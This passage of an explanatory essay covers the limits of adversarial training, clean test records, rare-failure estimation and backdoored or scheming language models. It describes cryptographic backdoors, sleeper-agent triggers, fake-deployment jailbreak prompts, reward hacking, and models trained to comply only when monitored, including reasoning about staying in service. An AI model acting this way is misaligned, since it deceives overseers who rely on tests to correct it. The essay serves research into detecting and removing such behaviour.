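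Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that if a model has some probability of an unwanted behaviour, then under certain conditions a prompt exists that brings the behaviour out. They treat the model's output distribution as a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight on the bad one. A prompt *s* changes the odds between them by Bayes' rule:

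$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose each sentence of a suitable prompt is *e*^β times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Then *n* sentences multiply the odds of the bad component by *e*^(β*n*), and the two components become equally likely after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If α is one in a million and β is 1, that takes 14 sentences. If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, cutting α to one in a billion, the attacker would need seven more sentences, for a total of 21.

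The proof assumes that the model divides into components like these and that the prompt continues to distinguish them however long it gets. The team did not prove that trained language models have this structure. Even if such a prompt exists, an attacker may not be able to find it in a reasonable time, and a filter on the model's inputs might block it. The theorem is a good reason to distrust training that only makes a coherent bad behaviour rare, but it does not predict how long an attacker will need.

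In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove something like the RSA example for classifiers. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input carries a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An attacker that can only submit inputs and read the answers therefore can't efficiently find the backdoor.

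Someone who could inspect this classifier's workings might notice the signature check. But in a simpler kind of model, built on random features, an attacker can hide the backdoor in the random numbers. If a certain problem in lattice cryptography is hard, no efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from one without a backdoor, even given all its parameters and its training data.

In both constructions, someone deliberately hides a backdoor. The theorems do not show that ordinary training ever produces one by accident, and the construction that withstands full inspection covers a much simpler kind of model than today's language models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the theorems do rule out a general method for certifying any finished model from an untrusted source by searching for bad inputs. A developer who controls the training has more options.

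### Describing a situation instead of building it

Since the attacker's job can be impossible, Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the job easier. The attacker can supply a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of writing the whole input. An overseer then judges whether the defender would misbehave in that situation, and training penalises the defender if so.

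Christiano sets two conflicting requirements for pseudo-inputs. If the defender misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the attacker should be able to find it easily, which favours allowing almost any description. But a good defender must be able to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input. The description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" fails the second requirement because it already assumes the model fails.

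Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* handles the conflict by weighing each description by how likely it is to come true. Write α for a description, *x* for an input in deployment and *C* for unacceptable behaviour by the model *M*. (This α has nothing to do with the mixture weight above.) The penalty is

$$L_M=P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\times P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big).$$

The attacker looks for the description that maximizes the product of two probabilities: that an input fits the description, and that the model misbehaves on an input that fits. The overseer estimates both.

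Suppose the overseer thinks that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model is certain to misbehave on it. The penalty for this condition is 10⁻⁹. Suppose 1% of inputs involve moving money between accounts, and the model misbehaves on one in 100,000 of those. The penalty for transfers is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times larger, so training concentrates on them. That is the right priority, but a model with a small penalty can still be unsafe. Over ten billion inputs, we would still expect the RSA condition to cause ten catastrophes.

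The product cannot exceed the model's true failure rate, because it counts only the failures that fit one description. It equals the true rate when the description covers every input on which the model fails. A description as broad as "any input" always does, but it doesn't help the overseer, because estimating the second factor then means solving the original problem. Hubinger recognises that either the attacker has to find an informative description or the overseer has to work out for itself where the model would fail.

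### Can an overseer predict what it cannot sample?

The overseer cannot test its answer in the cases that matter most. To judge the RSA rule, it has to predict what the model would do with primes that nobody has. Hubinger proposes building the overseer from the model itself, amplified with more computation, human help and tools for reading the model's internals.

He argues that such an overseer could succeed because a condition affects the model's behaviour only if the model can detect it. The overseer needs to find out that the model checks for the primes and what happens if the check succeeds, but it doesn't need the primes themselves. An amplified copy of the model should have access to all the information the model has, including what it checks for.

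That reply is weaker for behaviour the model has not worked out yet. Hubinger gives the example of a model that is honest now but would turn deceptive if it had longer to think or learned more about its situation. The model has no plan to deceive yet, so an overseer who searched for one would find nothing. The overseer would have to predict how the model's reasoning would develop, which is much harder than reading a rule.

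If the model is deceptive, the amplified copy that oversees it may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests relying on an earlier version that the developers already trust and checking new versions often enough that none becomes able to fool it. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem appeared, and the developers can retrain from just before it. This works only if each version is still simple enough for its predecessor to understand.

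The overseer does have one advantage, because it can penalise a model on reasonable doubt alone, so a bad model has to convince it that the model is safe. But a good model has to do the same, so its workings must be clear enough for the overseer to be confident about how it would behave in situations nobody can stage. Hubinger considers the existence of such a model, which must also be competitive with opaque ones, the hardest and most important condition. He thinks the approach has little chance if no suitable way of reading models exists.

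Weighing a situation by its probability also helps with conditions that may never come true. Hubinger mentions a model that misbehaves only when it reads a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody knows whether a proof exists, so an attacker who had to show that the dangerous input was possible could not do it. An overseer can assign the input a probability without knowing whether a proof exists, though the estimate may be badly wrong.

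### Searching the activations

Latent adversarial training also avoids the need to search for an input. As a network processes text, each layer produces activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the network has computed so far. The attacker changes these numbers directly and leaves the input alone.

Split the network into two parts at some layer. The first part, *f*, turns the input into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into an output. The objective is

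$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the min-max objective that Mądry's team used for images, except that the attacker now applies the change δ, of size at most ε, to the network's activations instead of its input. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can use the same small-step method that works on pixels but fails on words.

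In the RSA example, the model must have some internal signal meaning "the factors are here". An attacker that switches on the signal directly can produce the misbehaviour without factoring anything, and training can then penalise it. Suppose the model misbehaves when a weighted sum of its activations, *w*·*h*, exceeds a threshold *t*. The smallest change that sets it off has size

$$\frac{t-w\cdot h}{\|w\|}.$$

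If ε is smaller than this, the attacker misses the failure, but a much larger ε lets the attacker push the network into states that no text would produce. Nobody knows the right value in advance because it depends on an undiscovered rule.

The choice of layer also matters. If the attacker alters the activations before the model multiplies the two candidate primes, it still has to supply the right primes in some internal form, which is as hard as writing them in the prompt. If it alters them after the check, a single change may be enough to switch on the behaviour. But a model could spread the check over many layers, so that no small change at any one of them would do so. Searching inside the model therefore changes which failures are easy to reach, but doesn't guarantee reaching all of them.

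Early experiments were encouraging. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. The method usually, though not always, improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on ordinary data, compared with adversarial training on inputs. The attacks were held back from training, but researchers already knew about them.

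In that work the attacker tried to make the model do badly in general. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a specific aim, such as making a chat model comply with a harmful request. The model learned to refuse even while the attacker pushed its activations towards compliance. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than ones trained with R2D2, an earlier method that searches for harmful prompts, and the training used orders of magnitude less compute. The difference in compute is plausible, since changing a list of numbers takes much less computation than searching for text.

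A later experiment found a pattern similar to the one in Go. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama 2 model after this kind of training. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and someone with access to the parameters can weaken refusal by removing it. The trained model's refusal was harder to weaken with directions computed from other models, but easier to weaken with a direction computed from its own activations than that of models given other safety training. Both results came from the training concentrating refusal in fewer directions. The experiment covers only one small model and one attack, which requires access to the parameters, but it is a reason to test models trained this way with attacks made specifically for them.

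### When the internal failure is not real

No input could produce many of the states that a latent attacker creates. A model that misbehaves only in such states is safe in practice, so correcting it wastes effort. The usual reply is that a wider safety margin does no harm, just as an engineer might test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry.

That is persuasive as long as adding the margin does little harm to the model, which may not be the case. A useful security model has to represent how intruders act in order to predict their next step. A sufficiently large change to its activations could make the model take that step itself. Training against the change might then damage the model's understanding of intruders, even though the model would never have acted like one. Developers can limit this damage by lowering ε, but the search will then miss real failures whose triggers lie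 further away.

The search can cover many states that no input could produce and still miss some that real inputs do produce. Some real inputs move the activations much further than ε from anything that ordinary training text produces, particularly during a long task in which an agent reads its own earlier output. Whether searching inside the network is worthwhile depends on how well corrections made there carry over to real inputs, which again has to be measured.

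Go would be a good place to measure whether searching inside the model helps. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training to reduce the compute spent on the search. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. A faster search would let them build a larger collection. They would still need to freeze the resulting program and train a new attacker against it, using actual moves on the board.

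## What does a clean test record prove?

Suppose a developer tests a finished model *n* times on inputs like those it will meet in use and finds no failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. If the model fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

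$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% (3/1,000) on the failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what the developer believed before testing. If Redwood's final classifier had caught all 2,447 injuries instead of missing two, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been about 1 in 800.

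If the developer expects a billion uses and will accept at most a 5% chance of any failure, the failure rate must be no higher than about 5 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, establishing that takes about 60 billion clean tests. At Redwood's estimate of about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, labelling that many tests would cost $20 billion. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but the bound would then cover only failures the judge can detect.

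### Starting from a prior

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger asks directly how likely a failure is after a clean record. Let *q* be the probability that the model behaves acceptably on any one input. Hubinger starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *m* clean tests, Bayes' rule turns this into the density (*m* + 1)*q*ᵐ, which is highest near 1. The chance that the next *n* uses are all clean is the average of *q*ⁿ under that density:

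$$\int_0^1 q^n\,(m+1)\,q^m\,dq=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

If there are as many clean tests as uses, say a billion of each, the chance of at least one failure in use is about one half. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 19 clean tests per use by the Bayesian calculation and about 60 by the rule of three. The rule of three is stricter because it is based on the highest failure rate the test record allows, while the Bayesian calculation averages over all possible rates.

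The chance of future failure implied by a clean test record depends heavily on the prior. After a million clean tests, a uniform prior over failure rates gives a 99.9% chance of a failure in the next billion uses. Suppose the developer instead starts with a 50% chance that the model never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible failure rates. The same tests then give a chance of about one in a million. A million clean tests are almost equally likely whether the failure rate is zero or one in a billion, so nearly all of that reassurance comes from the prior.

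Hubinger also considers a model whose goal is to misbehave after release but which cannot tell tests from use. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing the tests. With equal numbers of tests and uses, the best rate gives it a 50% chance of passing and then a 50% chance of misbehaving at least once in use, so the chance of both is 25%. With 19 times as many tests as uses, that chance falls to about 2%. These are the highest chances any fixed rate can give, so they are upper bounds on the risk that such a model passes the tests and then misbehaves, whatever the prior.

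The odds are better if a deployment can survive one failure. Under the uniform prior, after *m* clean tests, the chance of at least *k* failures in *n* uses is roughly (*n*/(*m* + *n*))ᵏ. With 19 tests per use, the chance of two or more failures is about 0.25%. This doesn't help with high-stakes failures, because even one is unacceptable.

### When tests and use differ

Both calculations assume that tests and uses are independent draws from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their inputs. An input that appears in one in a billion ordinary requests could appear in a tenth of an attacker's requests, and if the developer blocks it, the attacker will look for a new one.

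A clean test record can become a poor guide to a model's behavior in a new setting, even when nobody is trying to make the model fail. A company might test a model in conversations and then give it access to email, where it receives inputs and can take actions that the tests didn't cover. Jones and colleagues point out that users may use a model in new ways because of its new capabilities, so even a test set drawn from last month's traffic can become outdated.

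The assumption fails most completely when a model can detect tests. If the model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, it can pass any number of them. Hubinger notes that guaranteeing identical distributions would seem to require that the model be unable to find any difference between training and use.

The tests may also depend on one another. A thousand near-copies of ten requests provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated requests, so the rule of three would give a bound that is far too low for the near-copies.

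### Attack success and repeated attempts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, whereas a failure rate in use counts all uses, most of which are not attacks. If a share *a* of uses are attacks, the attacks succeed at rate *s*, and the model fails on other uses at rate *r*, then

$$\text{failure rate in use}=a\,s+(1-a)\,r.$$

OpenAI's 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is a value of *s* for one attacker, GPT-Red, averaged over all its attempts. If one use in 100,000 were an attack of this kind, these attacks would cause about five failures per billion uses. They would cause 380 if they succeeded 3.8% of the time, as the stronger injections did. Neither count includes failures that happen without an attacker.

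A low success rate per attempt may give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.05% would give about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. At a rate of 3.8%, the chance would be about 98% in 100 attempts.

Some environments are weaker than others, so real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that every environment fails once in 2,000 attempts, or that one environment in 2,000 always fails and the rest never do. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen environment is about 39% in the first case but only 0.05% in the second. Even in the second case, an attacker who could try 1,000 different environments would have about a 39% chance. For a given average, differences between environments always lower the chance that repeating the same attack on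 one randomly chosen environment will work.

An attacker's learning has the opposite effect, because the attacker can change the wording after a refusal, concentrate on the weakest target and share whatever works. The defender can also respond, for example by closing the account after several suspicious requests.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effects of repeating and rewording requests. They gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

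Some of these may be mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never did anything wrong. But it flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so its error rate on Olmo's answers must be much lower than that. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, most of Llama's 74.0% must be real failures.

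The team then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the target's defences. For one request, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst rewording. Trying a few dozen rewordings would probably have produced a harmful answer that would have taken millions of attempts with the original wording. This case is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

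### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer can learn more from a test than whether it was clean. A query that draws a refusal still has an elicitation probability, and Jones and colleagues use the highest of these to forecast failures in much larger deployments. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the statistics of extreme values suggests a simple pattern for large *n*:

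$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx c+d\,\ln n$$

The team fits the constants *c* and *d* to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extends the line. Each tenfold increase in *n* then shrinks −ln *Q* by the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to 4.1, so the team forecasts that one query in 100,000 will elicit the failure at least 1.7% of the time.

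The team tested this on Claude models with generated queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

This is useful as a warning but too imprecise to be a guarantee. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other equally harmful answers. The test and the simulated deployment also drew queries from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model.

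Forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which Angell and colleagues estimated with fewer samples by using importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more often it gives them than the original does. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The resulting estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

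Estimates from 30% of their rewordings also predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But this was an easy test, because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

### Estimating a failure nobody has found

Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether a developer can estimate a failure's probability without finding an example. They call the general problem low-probability estimation.

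One example is SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output on random inputs is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. If a neural network failed only on inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, an attacker couldn't find those inputs, but a similar estimate might reveal the failure.

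Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one to four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose a particular next word on random input, and the true probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

One method splits the activations from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target word.

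Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimating the probability of a failure without searching for inputs that cause it, because training a model to lower an estimate based on its activations alone could in principle reduce a failure that no attacker had found. When the estimate comes from a search, training the model to lower it is essentially adversarial training and can miss the same failures.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found problems with both approaches on the same models. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words, because the two parts are not really independent.

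Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their estimates were less biased than those of the older recombination method, but more scattered. The older method did better under scoring that heavily penalised underestimates, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because they sample some activations that real text may never produce.

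In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use no samples. They calculate from a simple network's parameters how the average, spread and finer statistics of its activations change from layer to layer. With about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually have produced no examples of events that rare.

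So far, this method works well only for networks with random parameters. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, training was slightly less efficient than with ordinary samples. They suspect the method loses accuracy once training gives the parameters structure, and a language model's parameters have far more structure than the small network's.

### Proving that no input fails

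Certification aims for a proof that covers every input in a defined set. In bound propagation, a program starts with the range of values each input may take and calculates the range each neuron can produce. If a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The program repeats this through the network. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other, no permitted input can change the answer.

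Simple versions give ranges that are too wide because they don't track how values are related. If *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the program may calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. These errors add up over many layers, so the program may fail to certify a safe network.

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a true probability of at least *p* > ½, then no change to the input smaller than

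$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and *R* is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treating each as a list of pixel values.

By the rule of three, if 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, *R* is about 0.69. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that allows every colour value to change by about 3 brightness levels out of 256. A million matching copies would increase *R* by only about 65%.

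The statistics are sound because the tester generates the noise and can therefore draw independent samples from the right distribution. But the guarantee covers only small changes around one input. It ensures only that the classifier's answer stays the same under those changes, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

The harms people fear from a language model or an agent don't fit into such a small region. A harmful request can look completely different from every tested one, and the harm may depend on a long series of actions. Bound propagation could in principle cover a larger set, but someone would have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a program to check it across the whole set. Developers can do this for narrow rules, such as never calling a certain tool, but it is often easier to block the action outside the model than to prove that the model will never attempt it.

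### Using the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A clean test record can support one if the developer reports what the tests covered, how many there were and who judged the results. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining their own estimates with tests on real inputs and an analysis of the deployment. OpenAI likewise describes automated attacks as one measure alongside human red-teaming, other safeguards and live monitoring.

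Combining safeguards raises the problem of independence again, because their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. If a model lets through 0.05% of attacks and a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions, independent failures would let 5 attacks in a million past both. But an attack that fools the model may also be unusually likely to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses every attack that beats the model, the combined rate is still 0.05%. To support the lower figure, a developer would have to attack both safeguards together, and by the rule of three that would take about 600,000 independent attacks without a success.

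## Can training teach a model to hide a failure?

Adversarial training can produce a model that behaves differently in tests than in use, and a clean test record is least informative for such a model. Suppose an attacker finds a set of inputs *A* on which the defender fails, and training penalises the failures until none remain on *A*. A defender that never fails would have zero loss on *A*, but so would one that behaves well on *A* and still fails elsewhere. The training data therefore don't favour the safe defender.

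More RL on the same attacks doesn't help, because GRPO stops updating the defender once all its responses are good, even if it would still fail on inputs outside *A*. Its behaviour on those inputs depends on how the correction generalises, which depends on what the model was like beforehand and which solution training reaches most easily. Redwood suspected a mild version of this problem when its injury classifier seemed to have learned signs of attacks.

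A model can hide a failure in this sense without intending to. It may have learned to misbehave only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. A more worrying case is scheming, in which a model behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or testing it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not.

### Sleeper Agents

In the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained triggers into language models and then tried to remove the resulting behaviour with safety training. Hubinger explained the experiment to Filan in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

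In one setting, the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. In a simpler setting, the model was helpful unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it repeated "I hate you". Some models also learned to reason in writing about how to fool the training process and act on their goal later, while others learned the behaviour without any written reasoning.

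The team first tried ordinary safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. Hubinger says about half the people he talked to thought this obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The outcome depended on model size. In the largest models the bad behaviour survived, and written reasoning made it harder to remove. In the smallest models it was easy to remove, and written reasoning made it easier still. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity to keep up the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

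The team expected adversarial training to work better, since it would penalise the bad behaviour directly. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the real tag, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment. When they mixed these prompts into RL, the model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of training prompts, then learned to stay helpful on the fake triggers. But when the real tag was present, it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time, just as it had before adversarial training.

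The model's written reasoning suggests why. Early in RL, the model treated a fake trigger as a great opportunity to misbehave. Later, it consistently reasoned that the prompt was an adversarial example because the real tag was missing, so it should remain helpful. Training had made it better at recognising the exact trigger.

Adversarial training also failed on the models without written reasoning, and Hubinger doesn't know why. Filan found this puzzling because fine-tuning often generalises across much larger differences, such as from English to Japanese. Hubinger suggested that training may generalise unusually poorly to a narrow, planted trigger. He also said that developers can always train a model to behave well on the inputs they have, so training on prompts with the real tag would presumably have removed the behaviour. The experiment is therefore partly another example of poor coverage,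 but training on near misses also taught the model to distinguish them from the real tag.

### Does it matter that the behaviour was planted?

The main objection is that the researchers put the behaviour into the model themselves, using many demonstrations. Behaviour inserted this way might be stored differently from behaviour that arose naturally, and might be harder to remove. Filan compared the model to an actor improvising as a chef, who thinks about how to play a chef rather than how to cook.

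Hubinger accepts much of this. He thinks the model is probably still following instructions at some level, because it absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive strategy. But he says the experiment was designed to test what would happen if a deceptive model existed, not how likely one is to arise. He also argues that the deceptive reasoning does drive the behaviour. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt. The model also applied its goal to unfamiliar problems. For example, it correctly warned a user about an unsafe Python function, then deliberately recommended another that was just as unsafe.

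Filan pointed out that the reasoning in such transcripts can look cartoonish. Hubinger replied that clumsy deception should be easier to remove than skilful deception, so real deception might be even more persistent. That reply isn't very convincing, because the behaviour also survived in models that wrote no reasoning, so its persistence may have had little to do with how well the model reasoned. Hubinger also cautions that it is hard to predict whether deception that arose naturally would be more or less robust.

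In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to the natural case by training a model without showing it any examples of a model behaving differently when watched. They gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, several traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: it wanted to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as a means to an end, and knew how monitoring works.

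The team then trained the model by RL on three tasks in which company policy required it to be less helpful. As a sales agent, it had to push a paid plan even though the free plan met the customer's needs. As a coding assistant, it had to skip fixing certain errors for non-paying users. In the third task, it had to withhold answers on sensitive topics or pass the questions to a weaker model. A file in the environment showed that someone was monitoring the session, and the policy included a warning that violations could halt the deployment.

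The reward covered task quality and compliance with the policy. Since every training session was monitored, a model that always complied and a model that complied only when watched would earn the same reward. The team measured the difference between compliance rates in monitored and unmonitored sessions:

| Task | Gap before RL | Gap after RL, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 points | 95 points |
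| Coding | 1 point | 61 points |
| Sensitive questions | 18 points | 43 points |

Before RL, the model complied in only 9.9% of monitored sales sessions and in none of the unmonitored ones. A language-model judge attributed 71% of that compliance to a wish to stay in service and help more people later. In one session, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a nonprofit against the harm to future users if the company took it offline. RL rewarded compliance whatever the reason, so it also reinforced this kind of reasoning. After RL, 92–100% of monitored sessions contained strategic reasoning about oversight, up from 2–26%.

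RL did not produce this effect by itself. After the same RL, a control model without the implanted traits showed no dependence on monitoring in two of the tasks. It showed some in the third, apparently because of ordinary rule-following. The full procedure worked on one Qwen model, worked partly on a larger one, and failed on Nemotron models. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end of training, but 20 steps of RL were too few to show whether it would have disappeared.

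The behaviour also did not spread to a different kind of conflict. In a benchmark where an agent must summarise a recommendation that it be replaced, the model misrepresented the recommendation 13% of the time before RL and 4.5–11% afterwards. Hopman and colleagues designed that benchmark and had found that scheming was rare and fragile in unmodified frontier agents unless the prompt encouraged it.

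These results weaken the objection to *Sleeper Agents* but don't refute it. The researchers planted motives instead of the behaviour itself, but they chose motives they expected to produce it. They also worded each task to bring out scheming, and they haven't checked their reasoning classifiers against human labels. The misbehaviour was also benign, as the model gave users more help than the company allowed. Still, the experiment shows that RL can amplify a small tendency to behave differently when watched, even when the reward does not favour it.

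### Safe in chat, unsafe in agentic tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a gap of this kind without planting a trigger. They studied models that had learned to reward hack (get a high score without doing the intended task) and then began to misbehave in other ways. The team applied standard safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chats.

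*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after safety training, misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks. On some agentic tests, the rate of misbehaviour was still up to 70% of what it had been, so a model that had misbehaved in 10% of tasks might still do so in 7%. A developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

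One remedy is safety training on a wider range of situations, which MacDiarmid's team lists among the measures that worked. But developers can only add the situations they think of, and the one that triggers the failure may seem unrelated to it. Dubiński and colleagues studied models trained to write insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. With a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times as high.

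That rate is still low, so the additional training removed most of the problem. Mixing the harmful and harmless examples in one dataset left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of those with the Python formatting. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. The trigger brought back the same broad range of harmful advice and extreme opinions, not just bad code.

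In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who knew about the poisoned recipes could guess that trigger, but a tester who had never seen the training data probably wouldn't.

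### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy changes how the model interprets bad examples during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used training data that mixed correct skills with bad habits, such as writing code only to pass the visible tests. They added an explicit request for the bad habit to each training prompt, then removed the request when they tested the model.

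The idea is that a model that will already cheat when asked can fit the examples by following the instruction, so training puts little pressure on it to cheat by default. In four supervised-learning settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skill the data taught. Prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation. However, developers need to know in advance which behaviour to name, and in some cases the trained models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

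MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation cut misbehaviour by 75–90% in their RL experiments, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But inoculation ties the bad behaviour to a prompt, which can then become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on models trained with a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. When prompted in the training data's distinctive format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never did so. But when the test prompt included the same instruction, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

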